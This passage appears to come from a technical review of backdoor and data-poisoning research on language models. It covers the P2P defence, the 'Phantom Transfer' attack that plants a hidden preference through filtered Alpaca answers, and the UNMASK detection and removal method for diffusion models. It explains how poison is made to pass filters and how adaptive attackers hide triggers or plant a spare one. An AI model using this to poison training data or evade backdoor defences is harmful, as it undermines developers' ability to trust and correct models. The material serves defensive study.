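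Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, avoid the search altogether. Their method, Poison-to-Poison, plants a second backdoor that the developer controls, and it acts during the fine-tuning on poisoned data. For a task with two labels, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, it works like this:

1. Take 20% to 30% of the training examples and add a harmless trigger, which is an ordinary prompt.
2. Give these copies new labels, 2 for negative and 3 for positive.
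3. Fine-tune the model on the original data and the copies together.
4. After training, add the harmless trigger to every input and accept only the new labels as answers.

The attacker has taught the model to answer 0 when the malicious trigger is present. When the harmless trigger is also present, the model should answer 2 or 3, and it has learned to choose between them based on the sentence's content. For free-text tasks, the copies get a fixed prefix before the answer instead of a new label.

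On the film-review sentences of SST-2, six attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded almost every time without a defence and between 4% and 11% of the time with P2P. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96%, so some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes. With moderate fitting, the same attacks succeeded between 54% and 98% of the time. P2P did less well on a set of product reviews, where up to 20% of attacks succeeded. On mathematics problems, P2P reduced the success rate from at least 85% to below 1%.

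P2P doesn't need a list of bad behaviours, but it does need examples that the attacker hasn't poisoned. The paper describes these reserved examples as generated by a language model or collected online, but its algorithm draws them from the possibly poisoned dataset. If 2% of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random fifth of the dataset would contain about 40 poisoned examples, and P2P would then teach the model to link the malicious trigger to the new label as well. Zhao and colleagues list the reserved examples as a possible security risk.

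These tests used six established attacks. An adaptive attacker would probably look for a trigger that changes how the model represents a sentence's sentiment, since that change might carry over to the new labels.

### Poison without a trigger or an obvious bad response

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives these methods little to simulate. The attacker instructs a language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer briefly, then has it answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset with 52,000 examples. Using about 100 search patterns and a language-model judge, the attacker deletes every answer that refers to the subject. The remaining answers look like a dataset for teaching brevity, but models fine-tuned on them come to favour the subject, even models from a different developer.

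The researchers tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's subject when asked for its favourite in 50 different ways. An unpoisoned model almost never does.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knows the attack and its subject | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
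| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on the same kinds of poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Paraphrasing didn't stop the attack, but it more than halved the success rate for three of the four subjects on this model. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the judge and the paraphrasing marginal, which understates the effect of the paraphrasing. The classifier stopped one attack in four. The count of 11 also includes the random removal in the first row, which is a control.

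The attacker had written every answer in these datasets, which is an extreme case for a filter. The judge flagged at most 6% of the answers, so nearly all the poison remained. The share of poison mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for their gibberish backdoor. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as harmful as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer can therefore weaken this attack by adding clean data.

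A backdoor version makes the model favour Catholicism when the prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. It worked with half of the data clean, and neither the informed judge nor the paraphrasing stopped it.

All 11 defences act on the data. None of them changes the loss, limits how closely the model fits the data, or trains the model against simulated triggers, so the results don't show whether such changes would help. A trimmed loss would have no clean examples to keep in the fully poisoned datasets. BEEAR could in principle train a model not to express an unwanted preference, but the developer would have to guess which preference that is.

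### Using the real trigger once it appears

Masked diffusion language models write text by filling in many masked tokens at once, whereas most language models write one token at a time. According to *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the two papers that introduced backdoors for these models both report that BEEAR leaves the backdoors intact.

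Their own method, UNMASK, waits for an input that contains the trigger. It masks each token of the prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. Many harmless words also have a large effect, so UNMASK multiplies this influence by

$$\frac{m}{m+c},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives the token when it can use the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability when the whole prompt is masked. A token with $m=0.001$ and $c=0.0001$ scores 0.91, because the context makes it less likely. If the context instead makes it likely, with $c=0.1$, the score is 0.01. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, UNMASK detected 99.3% of the inputs with a trigger.

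The removal step does change the training objective, although only after the poisoning. A frozen copy of the backdoored model, the teacher, receives a clean prompt. A second copy, the student, learns to make the same predictions with and without the trigger:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{j}\Big[ D\big(p^{\,j}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\,j}_{\theta}(x+\text{trigger})\big) + D\big(p^{\,j}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{\,j}_{\theta}(x)\big)\Big].$$

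The sum runs over the positions in the answer, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The defender needs 512 clean prompts, but does not need answers to them or a description of the bad behaviour. Across 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality of answers to clean prompts barely changed.

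Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who tried to hide the trigger from the influence score. While planting the backdoor, this attacker penalised any difference between the model's first predictions with and without the trigger. In the one configuration they tested, the penalty reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. Triggers made of ordinary words such as "please" didn't escape detection.

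These adaptive tests concern detection. Defenders must find a trigger before they can remove it, so if an attacker plants two triggers and uses only one, the other will probably remain in the model.
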